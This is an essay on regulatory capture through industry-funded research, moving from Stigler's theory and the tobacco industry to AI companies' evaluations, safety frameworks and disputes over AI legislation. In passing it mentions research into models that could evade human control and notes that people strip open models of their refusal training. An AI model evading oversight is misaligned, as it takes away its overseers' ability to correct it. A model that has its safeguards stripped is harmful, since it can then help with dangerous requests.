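# Regulatory capture through research agendas: how industry-funded and industry-dominated AI science can shape governance

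## What regulatory capture is and how research can cause it

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from an industry's influence on policymakers. The term covers laws, the rules that agencies write under them, and how officials enforce both. Most accounts of capture deal with money and access, such as campaign donations, lobbyists, and the prospect of a well-paid job after government. Industry can also influence policy through research. Regulators of technical products rely on studies to learn how dangerous a product is and which remedies work, and the companies that sell the product often pay for those studies, run them, or own the data behind them. In artificial intelligence (AI), companies do all three. Whether this tilts regulation, and in which direction, depends partly on what counts as capture, a concept scholars have widened considerably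 since the 1970s.

### From barriers to entry to weak rules

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, and that the rules work mainly for its benefit. He treated regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. Only the state can lawfully compel people, so an industry that influences how the state uses this power can obtain subsidies, control over who enters the business, limits on substitute products, or fixed prices, none of which it could buy on a market. Stigler expected companies to prefer control of entry to cash, because cash would attract new firms that would take a share of it. By his account, American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American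 airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938.

Stigler's theory also had to explain why voters put up with this. Carrigan and Coglianese summarise his answer in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Each voter has little reason to study a proposal on, say, truck weights, while a railway that competes with trucks has a great deal at stake. Stigler found that American states in the early 1930s set tighter truck weight limits where railways ran shorter hauls, because trucks threatened those railways most. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more and so competed with the train.

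The Texas rule is hard to explain without industry influence, but the general pattern is easier to explain. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that thinly populated states tend to have longer rail hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to hit, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set similar limits. A rule that benefits an industry is therefore weak evidence that the industry obtained it. They add that the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within a decade of Stigler's article, and adopted environmental and consumer rules that industry had fought, neither of which his theory predicted.

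A softer version of the theory has held up better. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman holds that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still favour large, established firms. For example, proving to the US Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and a big company can bear that cost more easily than a small one.

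Later writers added the opposite failure, in which an industry gets rules that are too weak, too late, or not enforced. Banking before the 2008 crisis is the standard example. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes how the Federal Reserve declined to enforce consumer protection statutes against the nonbank subsidiaries of bank holding companies, and how the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks calculate their required capital with their internal models. In return, the Commission received new oversight powers, which it hardly used.

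Both meanings appear in the debate over AI, and they suggest opposite remedies. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observe in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* that most people who warn of capture in AI policy have Stigler's version in mind, in which leading companies welcome licences and strict standards because smaller rivals cannot meet them. People with that worry will often want less regulation, while those who fear the banking pattern will want more of it, or at least better enforcement.

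### Two conditions

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a situation in which industry influence on policymakers produces a policy outcome that goes against the public interest.

In one hypothetical case, an agency proposes to require a certain carbon monoxide sensor in every gas heater. A heater company submits tests showing that the sensor fails in cold rooms, and the agency chooses a better one. This isn't capture, because the company's influence on the rule benefited the public. In a second case, the company never contacts the agency, but the agency's staff rely on an outdated table and set the carbon monoxide limit too high. People are harmed and the company saves money, but this is an ordinary mistake. It would be capture if the company knew from its own tests that the heaters were dangerous in cold rooms and obtained the loose limit by giving the agency only the results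 from warm rooms.

The definition is hard to apply, mostly because it relies on the term "public interest". The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation, some of them in conflict. Kwak has the same difficulty with banking, because a bad result does not prove that the policy was bad. A sensible gamble can fail, and many of the decisions that look foolish after 2008 had respectable arguments behind them at the time. He also separates strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, which removes part of a rule's benefit. I expect weak capture to be harder to detect, since the rule still does some good.

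The word "capture" is also often used more loosely. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to the framing of news stories, and reports 249 instances in 100 news articles. Those are instances of companies trying to shape policy or debate. The count does not establish how often they succeeded or whether the public was worse off as a result, and Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture.

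### Influence that works on honest officials

Lobbying and donations are the familiar routes to regulatory capture. A lobbyist argues the company's case to an official in person, and a donation or a future job gives the official something to gain. Wei and colleagues sort 15 mechanisms of capture into five categories, two of which, personal engagement and the shaping of incentives, cover these routes. The other three are information capture, cultural capture, and indirect capture, in which a company first influences a third party such as academics, auditors or journalists. Research matters most in these three, which can influence even officials who would never take a favour.

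In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the law professor Wendy Wagner gave "information capture" a narrow meaning, which is gaining control of a rule through excessive information. American law requires an agency to consider every submission on a proposed rule but doesn't limit their length or number, whereas courts limit the length of briefs. A company with engineers and lawyers can therefore submit thousands of pages of technical detail at little risk to itself. Each page takes up the agency's time, as well as time that consumer and environmental groups don't have. As the dispute grows more technical, these groups also find it harder to explain to donors why it matters, and they drop out. The agency is left with a lopsided record and threats of litigation that come mostly from one side. In Wagner's account, this can happen without anyone intending it, even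 when officials are determined to resist.

Wei and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any capture that works through what regulators know. Besides volume, they include selective disclosure (the heater company's warm-room results) and agenda-setting, where a company persuades officials to frame the problem its way, for instance as the fault of careless users.

Cultural capture works through the people regulators trust. Kwak argues that people lean towards the views of those they see as part of their own group, those they regard as having higher status, and those they know socially. He cites laboratory experiments in which people gave more money to members of their own group even when the experimenter had formed the groups arbitrarily. He also gives an anecdote from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank. An executive introduced himself to a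 man he took for one of the visitors. The man, who worked for the bank's existing regulator, told him, "No, I'm one of you."

It is hard to show that such feelings changed a rule. Engstrom (2013) contrasts the older theory, based on the material stakes of organised groups, with this newer one, in which an industry "somehow" gets regulators to think as it does. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that regulatory decisions always have several sufficient causes and that data on friendships and school runs are scarce. The experiments make cultural capture plausible but do not show how much policy it explains.

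In academic capture, a company influences researchers, by funding a project or endowing a laboratory, and the researchers then influence policymakers. Both steps are necessary, so a professor whose company-funded work no official ever reads may have a conflict of interest but has not captured anyone. This route is attractive to companies because officials discount what a lobbyist says about the lobbyist's own product but are less likely to discount a university study. Gift rules and lobbying registers barely cover it.

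### Five links from research to rule

Before research can change a rule, someone must ask a question, design a study and publish the result, and a regulator must learn of the result and act on it. A company can apply pressure at each of these steps. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed 68 publications on eight industries, including tobacco, pharmaceuticals, gambling and fossil fuels, and catalogued 64 specific tactics. Some involve secrecy or threats against scientists, but many are legal and ordinary. The review shows that the same tactics recur across industries. It doesn't show how much industry research is free of them, because it searched for literature on corporate influence and added sources to fill gaps.

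**Funders can influence which questions researchers ask.** The heater company could pay for good studies of how families ventilate their homes, but none of what its heaters emit. Legg and colleagues call studies like the ventilation ones "safe" research. The sugar industry is a real example. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest*, a 2025 paper, cites internal documents from 1959 to 1971 on how the industry funded work on a vaccine against tooth decay, which drew attention away from eating less sugar.

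A company can influence a study's findings through how it designs the study. For example, a heater company might test new heaters for a week in a warm room, when the danger lies in old heaters in a cold one. Every figure in its report would be accurate, but the report could still miss the danger. Reviewers have the same freedom when they choose which studies to include in a literature review.

A company can choose which of its research results to publish, unless a law or contract requires it to release them all. If it runs ten tests and seven give favourable results, it can withhold the other three. Choices about design and publication may both contribute to the funding effect, the tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor more often than comparable independent studies do.

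Companies can influence which research reaches regulators. Officials have limited time and may never see a paper in a specialist journal. A company can bring a study to their attention by writing a short summary, sending an expert to a hearing, holding a seminar or briefing reporters. It can also bury an unwelcome study under the kind of volume of material that Wagner describes.

When an agency is deciding whether to change a rule, the argument is over how much proof it needs before it acts. The heater company may say, sincerely or not, that the evidence of harm is too thin and that the agency should wait for a larger study. Companies have also tried to settle this question in advance for all cases. *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained* recounts that the tobacco industry joined with business coalitions that included the American Petroleum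 Institute to seek legislation on how research should be evaluated before anyone could cite it to support a policy.

A skewed study harms regulation only if it gets through the last two links. A finding about one link does not establish the others. Proof that sponsors get favourable results, for example, is weak evidence that an agency changed its mind. The first link is the hardest to investigate because a question nobody asked produces no faulty paper for critics to examine.

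### Why AI is a harder case

In AI the chain is shorter, and one company often controls most of it. Developers, the companies that train and release AI models, run evaluations to test what a model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it deceives its users. They publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model. Many also have a safety framework, a written policy that sets out the safeguards required at each level of dangerous capability. Third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer, test some models or review the developer's claims, but they generally need the developer's permission to access anything beyond the public version.

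Commercial AI models are harder for outsiders to study than most regulated products. A university chemist can buy a pesticide and test it on rats. The difference is one of degree, since drug companies also hold their own trial data, but a hospital can run another trial of a drug once it is on sale. Outside researchers can send questions to a commercial AI model, but the model usually stays on the company's computers, as do the training data and the records of what users asked it to do. Some developers let anyone download their models, which makes the models easier to study but does little to give researchers access to usage records. In addition, many of the people who know how to build and test the largest models work for the companies that sell them.

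Birhane and colleagues argue that industry's control over data, computing power, expertise and funding has made it harder to do critical research without industry involvement. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) starts from similar facts, which are that innovation is fast, resources are concentrated and regulators know less than the companies. It warns against hasty legislation on the ground that industry will end up shaping the rules. Wei and colleagues accept the risk but consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, because regulators need the technical knowledge. An agency that refused to hear from developers would know very little about the models it was supposed to regulate.

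The heater company had to get its studies past an agency that could buy a heater and test it in a cold room if it doubted them. An AI developer chooses which dangers to test for, designs the evaluation, and decides what goes into the system card. It also proposes, in its safety framework, how bad a result must be before anyone has to act.

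## The case that industry-led research weakens and delays regulation

A company that controls most of the steps between a question about its product and a rule governing that product may be able to weaken the rule or delay it for years. Three works apply this argument to technology companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares the companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. *The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) argues that academics who study AI have come to depend on the companies for data and computing power. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies can hold back the evidence that regulators wait for. The argument does not require researchers to be dishonest. Many of the scientists funded by the tobacco industry's research programme, the argument's main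 precedent, did sound work.

### The tobacco precedent

In 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then a leading source of medical information for Americans, ran an article called "Cancer by the carton" about new studies linking smoking to lung cancer. Some of the industry's own scientists took the link seriously. Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette company RJ Reynolds, surveyed 78 papers in 1953 and concluded that they tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. The companies turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, whose head, John Hill, advised them to become a major sponsor of medical research. PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science* quotes the historian Allan Brandt, who considered this clever because sponsorship implied that the existing studies were inadequate and made the industry look like a committed participant in science.

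On 4 January 1954 the tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, aimed at an estimated 43 million Americans. In *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), they told readers there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer and promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". A new Tobacco Industry Research Committee would handle the money, with advice from scientists who had no stake in cigarettes. In 1964 the industry renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research.

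The council paid for a good deal of real science. By 1986 it claimed to have provided more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 published papers. However, Abdalla and Abdalla report that most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually made the funding decisions, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They preferred basic research on cancer or studies of other possible causes of lung disease, such as keeping pet birds. Clarence Little, who chaired the scientific advisory board, testified in a 1960 court case that the committee had run no studies of tobacco smoke because nobody had ever proved that smoke was carcinogenic. In a 1989 survey of the council's grantees, only one in six said that their research had anything to do with smoking and health. Most of the grantees believed that smoking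 caused serious disease, but the council could fund them without harming the industry because they were studying other subjects, such as cell biology.

The industry then used the unfinished research as an argument. In the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), the public health professor David Michaels quotes an internal memo that states "doubt is our product". The industry sent doctors a newsletter with items such as "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men". In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice president of the industry's Tobacco Institute, wrote that its strategy for nearly twenty years had included "encouraging objective scientific research as the only way to resolve the question". An official who accepted this would wait for the next study, and the industry could always fund another. When European governments considered rules on second-hand smoke in the 1980s, Philip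 Morris looked for scientists with no previous tobacco connections who might testify against the rules, as part of the Whitecoat Project.

Whistleblowers and lawsuits eventually made the internal documents public. The first research based on them appeared in 1995, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. A 1998 legal settlement dissolved the council and two similar bodies, and in 2006 a federal court barred American tobacco companies from re-creating them. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* quotes the court's finding of a "lengthy, unlawful conspiracy to deceive the American public".

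In *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, Brandt (2012) concludes that the controversy manufactured by the tobacco industry undercut regulation. The length of the delay is hard to estimate. Congress required warnings on cigarette packs in 1965, while the industry's research council was still awarding grants, and we can't observe what would have happened without the council.

Michaels gives an example from the chemical industry with a clearer link to a particular rule. In 2002 West Virginia had to decide how much of certain perfluorinated compounds was safe in drinking water. On the recommendation of a consulting firm hired by DuPont, it chose 150 parts per billion, which was 150 times the level that DuPont considered safe internally at the time.

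### The comparison with technology companies

Abdalla and Abdalla's "The Grey Hoodie Project" takes four goals that a company can pursue by funding universities from the literature on tobacco, and looks for similar conduct by large technology companies for each. Its title refers to the tobacco industry's Whitecoat Project, with a programmer's hoodie replacing the doctor's coat.

| Goal | Tobacco companies | Technology companies |
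|---|---|---|
| Look socially responsible | Jurors in a 1990 Mississippi trial saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council supported | By 2020 Google was publicising more than 200 research papers on responsible AI |
| Influence universities and their events | Imperial Tobacco withheld money from a University of Toronto law conference after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor | From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS, the top machine learning conference, had an organiser with ties to these companies |
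| Influence what scientists study | Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds worked with politicians to block federal funding for Stanton Glantz, a scientist who opposed them | Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult public relations staff on certain topics |
| Find sympathetic academics | The industry reserved funding for researchers who would testify for it at legislative hearings | Eric Schmidt of Google cited a Google-funded paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning who had paid for it |

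The evidence in the technology column is weaker. Imperial Tobacco punished a university for something its students did, whereas a workshop organiser who once worked at Google may have had no effect on the discussion. Google's instruction about tone applied to its own employees. Abdalla and Abdalla suspect that Google's grants to academics go through similar checks, but have no document showing this. They do not claim that the companies set out to influence academia, because they cannot prove it. They also admit that they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, after early readers of the paper refused to believe that funding could sway anyone.

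Abdalla and Abdalla's survey of academics is more systematic. In 2020 they searched the websites and CVs of tenure-track computer science researchers at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. Forty-nine of them had published at least one paper on the ethics or social impact of AI since January 2015, and 33 of the 49 had enough information online to be classified. Nineteen of the 33 (58%) had received a grant or award from one of the companies as faculty members. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted company funding during a doctorate or postdoctoral position, and any past work for a company, including internships, 32 of the 33 (97%) had a tie.

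The 97% leaves out 16 people whose funding could not be traced. If none of them had ties, the share would be 65%, and if all of them did, it would be 98%. I suspect the true figure was somewhat below 97%, because a single internship on a CV was enough to establish a tie, while ruling ties out required information about grants, graduate funding and past jobs. The wide definition also includes some fairly remote connections. For example, it would count Mohamed Abdalla, who discloses that he once interned at Google.

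Companies do not appear to have singled out ethics researchers. Among all AI faculty with traceable funding at the four universities, 48 of 83 had direct grants or awards, the same 58% share as among ethics researchers. The survey covered only elite departments and did not test whether faculty with industry ties reached different conclusions from those without. Still, a regulator seeking advice in 2020 from an AI ethics expert in one of these departments would have had trouble finding one with no past connection to the industry.

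### Rules that wait for evidence

Scientists linked smoking to lung cancer without help from cigarette companies, so the industry had to cast doubt on evidence that already existed. A technology company may be able to prevent evidence of harm from appearing at all.

Whittaker traces this power to the way modern AI works. In her view, the celebrated advances of the 2010s came mainly from huge amounts of data and computing power held by a few companies, rather than from scientific breakthroughs. Academics who want to study such systems therefore need the companies' resources, whether or not they take a grant. She compares this with the American military's influence over science during the Cold War, which shaped what academics studied and led to the punishment of dissenters. She fears that policymakers and the people AI harms will lose critical research just when they need it most.

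Public money may not remove the dependence. The US government planned a National AI Research Resource to give academics more computing power, but Whittaker told FedScoop that it would be "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech", because the government would license the infrastructure from the same companies. Relying on companies for computing power still seems a lesser problem than relying on them for data, because a professor can usually publish whatever she finds using rented servers but has to ask a company for its records.

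Bak-Coleman and colleagues concentrate on the records. Their argument has three premises:

1. Governments should restrict a profitable product when there is clear evidence that it causes harm and no good alternative to the restriction, so rules of this kind tend to come late.
2. Technology companies control the data that could supply this evidence, and much of the money for studying it.
3. Evidence of harm can lead to rules that cost a company money, which gives the company a reason to withhold the evidence or slow its collection.

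It follows that the companies can delay regulation by delaying the research, which is a form of information capture.

The second premise has good support. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported spending $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. Federal grants for research on misinformation and disinformation totalled $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration. Most of Meta's spending presumably goes on products, but one per cent of its 2024 research and development budget would exceed all of those grants. Academics who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing programme with Meta, waited almost two years for any data. After they had produced several papers, it emerged that the dataset lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that Meta did this on purpose, but the research was still late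 and faulty.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues rely on leaks for their third premise. Four Meta employees gave Congress internal documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children. They reported that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children who used its virtual reality headsets. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues take such leaks as a sign that much more research has been suppressed. They may well be right, but people leak the documents that alarm them, so leaks are a poor guide to the rest of a company's research.

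The first premise describes a policy that governments choose and could change. Where a company must prove its product safe before selling it, as with new drugs, it loses sales when research is slow, so it has a strong incentive to finish it quickly. Michaels wants a similar rule for chemicals, which he thinks should not be presumed safe. Whether AI rules should wait for evidence of harm is a separate dispute, but the power that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe is greatest where they do wait.

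Most of their evidence comes from social media. Their main example from AI is the researcher Timnit Gebru. By their account, Google fired her after she refused to retract a paper on problems with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The argument should also apply to harms, such as emotional dependence, that show up only in records of chatbot use, because the developer holds those records. It applies less well to dangers that outsiders can find by questioning the model themselves.

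### Where AI differs from tobacco

Cigarette companies maintained into the late 1990s that nobody had proved smoking harmful. Leading AI companies, by contrast, warn the public about their own products, sometimes about possible catastrophes. This is a problem for the view that AI companies behave like tobacco companies. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* draws a response from an interview Whittaker gave to *Slate*. She contrasts the harm that AI already does to marginalised people with the potential harm to very powerful people that dominates the warnings, and she repeatedly points to the companies' reliance on surveillance. On this view, a company can safely talk about a future catastrophe if doing so keeps officials away from its present business.

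The tobacco industry also expressed concern in public. It ran "youth smoking prevention" programmes, often with governments, and *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that their real purpose, according to internal documents, was to fight regulation. A company can therefore express concern publicly while resisting rules. But the cigarette companies denied the danger, and a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be taking a risk by telling legislators that its product might be catastrophic. To show that Whittaker's answer is right, someone would have to find a rule on present harms that governments dropped or postponed because of the warnings.

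Another difference is that AI research helps build the product. The tobacco council's grants did little to improve cigarettes, so its motives were open to suspicion from the start. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* points out that basic and applied research overlap in AI. The transformer, a design for AI models that researchers at Google Brain invented in 2017, began as basic research. Industry models used it almost immediately, and it became a crucial part of ChatGPT. A company that funds a computer science department may just want better models and people to hire, which would explain much of what Abdalla and Abdalla found in their survey.

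They reply that an academic who needs a grant will drift towards questions the funder likes, even if nobody at the company intends it. They would let companies fund technical research, but propose separating research on AI ethics from computer science departments so that only the ethics research would need to be financially independent. It would be hard to classify work such as making a model refuse dangerous requests, which is both a safety measure and a product feature. Tobacco research had a similar difficulty. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes how, around 1970, the US National Cancer Institute invited cigarette companies to help plan its search for a less hazardous cigarette because they had product expertise that it lacked.

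The comparison with tobacco is weakest on documentary evidence. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because courts forced the companies to open their files, and no comparable archive exists for AI companies. Abdalla and Abdalla answer that the worst evidence against tobacco companies also came out only after years of litigation, and that the companies' public conduct before then looked much like what technology companies do now. They are right that the lack of an archive does not show that AI companies are innocent. But a company that honestly wanted to make its products safer would also pay for ethics research, send staff to conferences and publicise the results, so a company's intentions cannot be inferred from such conduct. Internal documents sometimes do show intentions, but the nearest equivalent to the tobacco files so far is the Meta leaks, which deal with social media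 and virtual reality.

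## The case that safety research helps leading AI companies write the rules

Unlike the cigarette companies, several leading AI companies pay researchers to look for catastrophic dangers in their own products, such as a model that could evade human control. Some critics think this safety research is the companies' best way to get favourable rules, but they disagree about which rules the companies want. Some think the companies want strict laws, because audits and licences would burden smaller rivals more, while others think they want to avoid strict laws by offering their own tests and promises instead.

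### Audits and licences as a barrier to rivals

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, is the best-known advocate of the entry-barrier view. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

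Sacks applies Stigler's reasoning, with safety research as the first step. He argues that the research persuades legislators that an advanced model could cause a catastrophe, so they require audits or approvals that a startup can't afford. MRC Free Speech America (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wants a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models". In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) reports that Sacks later called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval.

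The dispute grew in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the leading developers slow down together and let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Sacks replied that the two companies already set the pace and could slow down without anyone's permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes him telling them to stop pretending that "antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He wrote that if they didn't slow down on their own, it would show they were after regulatory capture.

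His position has a gap, because he also told the two companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it, and antitrust law restricts such agreements between competitors. Amodei gave that restriction as a reason for wanting the government to mediate. The columnist Erick Erickson, writing in Townhall, treats the same passage as the strongest evidence for Sacks's case, because it shows the head of a dominant firm inviting Washington into a discussion of how fast each competitor will move.

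Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also worries about a "safety cartel", but he wants more regulation. In the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he accepts that many people in the companies sincerely hold their views about safety. He objects to letting them decide which risks are acceptable, and points to the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and report serious incidents.

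### What an audit would cost a small firm

Erickson argues that audits are fixed costs, which a large company can absorb easily and a startup cannot. Legal liability, he says, grows with what a product does and would therefore cost Anthropic more. If an audit cost $5 million regardless of the developer's size, the burden on small developers would depend on whether the law exempted firms with annual revenue below $500 million.

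| Annual revenue | Audit as a share of revenue, no exemption | Audit as a share of revenue, with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | 0% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Erickson is right if there is no exemption, since few startups could spend a quarter of their revenue on an audit. The exemption shifts the heaviest burden to a firm that has just reached $500 million in revenue. That firm spends a hundred times as large a share of its revenue on the audit as the largest firm does, and if its profit margin is 10%, the audit costs a tenth of its profit. This is a real disadvantage, but it would rarely keep a firm out of the market.

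Amodei cites such exemptions in his defence. According to Kahn, he told his critics that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. Erickson warns that under an approval process based on model size, "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not". He treats the threshold as a standard that companies must meet, but under the rules Amodei describes, startups below it do not have to comply.

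A startup with almost no revenue might still exceed a threshold based on training costs. But if it spends $1 billion training a model, a $5 million audit adds 0.5% to that cost. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said the worry about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

The entry-barrier argument rests on approval delays and the content of the standard as well as the audit fee. Waiting for approval is harder for a company whose first advanced model is in the queue than for one that already sells several. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors have to spend more.

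Rules could also exclude a kind of product. Erickson names Meta as the competitor with most to lose, because it releases open models that anyone can download. By his account, Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, so it could easily afford any plausible audit fee. But it would struggle to meet a duty to keep control of a model after release, because people can alter a model once they have downloaded it. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla report from September that put the best open models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, so closed developers have a commercial reason to want such a duty. There is also a safety reason for it, because people already strip open models of the training that makes them refuse dangerous requests. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models while addressing their specific risks.

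There is little evidence that technology companies usually seek barriers of this kind. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, partly because industry might capture it, yet concedes that the technology industry has rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. Experts discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition in only three of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted. One of these experts, interviewed in early 2024, thought that AI companies weren't seeking such protection because they had yet to commercialise their products. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, according to Kahn, so this reason no longer holds.

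### Voluntary standards in place of law

Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared the opposite outcome, in which industry influence leads to weak rules or none. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) explain how safety research could contribute to this. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 study of file-sharing programs. A company can use technology to avoid an existing law, for example by encrypting personal data and then arguing that privacy law no longer covers it. It can also try to influence future laws. Wu had lobbying in mind, but Yew and Judge argue that evaluations, open models and techniques for controlling AI behaviour can serve the same purpose.

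Their main example is evaluations, and their argument has four steps:

1. A developer publishes a safety framework.
2. It presents its evaluations as rigorous, so that the framework's promises look credible.
3. When legislators propose a binding law, it replies that the science of evaluation is too young, and that governments should help the science mature.
4. Companies, universities and government institutes improve the evaluations, which makes the voluntary framework look more credible still.

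Anthropic has done both. Its safety framework describes evaluations as providing "strong evidence" about a model's abilities. In 2024 Amodei wrote of a proposed California law, SB 1047, that the "nascency" of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". These positions can be consistent. A test may be reliable enough to make a company look more closely at its model but too unreliable to justify a court fine. Amodei's objection to prescriptive laws also doesn't rule out other kinds.

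Yew and Judge argue that a technique can protect the public and also weaken the case for a law. They do not claim that the safety techniques fail or that the companies' stated reasons are false. Their argument is hard to refute because almost any precaution a company takes before a law exists could count as an attempt to prevent one.

The case is more persuasive where a company made a specific request. In 2021 Google told the European Union that AI innovation depended on open-source software and that the AI Act should exempt it. The final Act exempts much open-source AI, although this does not prove that Google's request caused the exemption.

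The fight over SB 1047 supports their view better than it supports Sacks's. The bill would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest AI companies for a narrow class of advanced models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that large parts of the industry still fought it hard. Companies that wanted a barrier against small rivals had little reason to oppose it.

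By September 2026 Amodei was asking Congress to require transparency and third-party audits, which fits Sacks's theory better. But a law can require an audit and still leave the important choices to the company. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's centre for testing AI models, told the Associated Press that the companies had not asked for more oversight from that centre and were promising to set their own audit terms and pick their own evaluators. The Los Angeles Times ran the AP report as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*.

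In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) liken requests for better evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. They add that policymakers might read one prominent call for evidence-based AI policy differently if they knew some of its authors had conflicts of interest.

### Extinction and present harms

Others share Whittaker's complaint that warnings of catastrophe crowd out attention to present harms. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, gave the Associated Press the example of military AI systems that already kill people. *Brainrot* (2026) makes a similar argument about addiction to AI and the loss of skills through relying on it. It argues that these harms are neglected because corporate initiatives have so much influence over safety priorities. None of the three shows that the warnings caused the neglect.

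Some people who fear extinction also distrust the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now leads an advocacy group, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk serves to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act. He and Shoker disagree about the greatest danger, but both think the companies' warnings are taking the place of useful regulation.

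### Donors who hold shares in Anthropic

The Substack writer Kevin Bass (2026) claims that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, put Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures, and that the foundation funds both evaluators and journalism about the dangers of AI. Bass argues that these groups all gain if Anthropic prospers, so none of them can judge it independently. He concludes that METR, a nonprofit evaluator that Amodei suggested for the work inside Anthropic's offices, is "on Anthropic's payroll".

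The shares exist, and Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* quotes Moskovitz as saying they are "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". Their value is less certain. *Forbes* estimated the stake at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, or $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion. Bass presents this upper limit as a minimum, writing that the stake is worth more than $7.7 billion.

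He also says the shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. The foundation reported $10.1 billion in assets in its latest available tax filing but grouped its private investments together without naming Anthropic. If it valued the shares at $500 million, an earlier *Forbes* estimate, its other assets were worth $9.6 billion. Unless those have shrunk, even a $7.7 billion stake would be less than half of the total.

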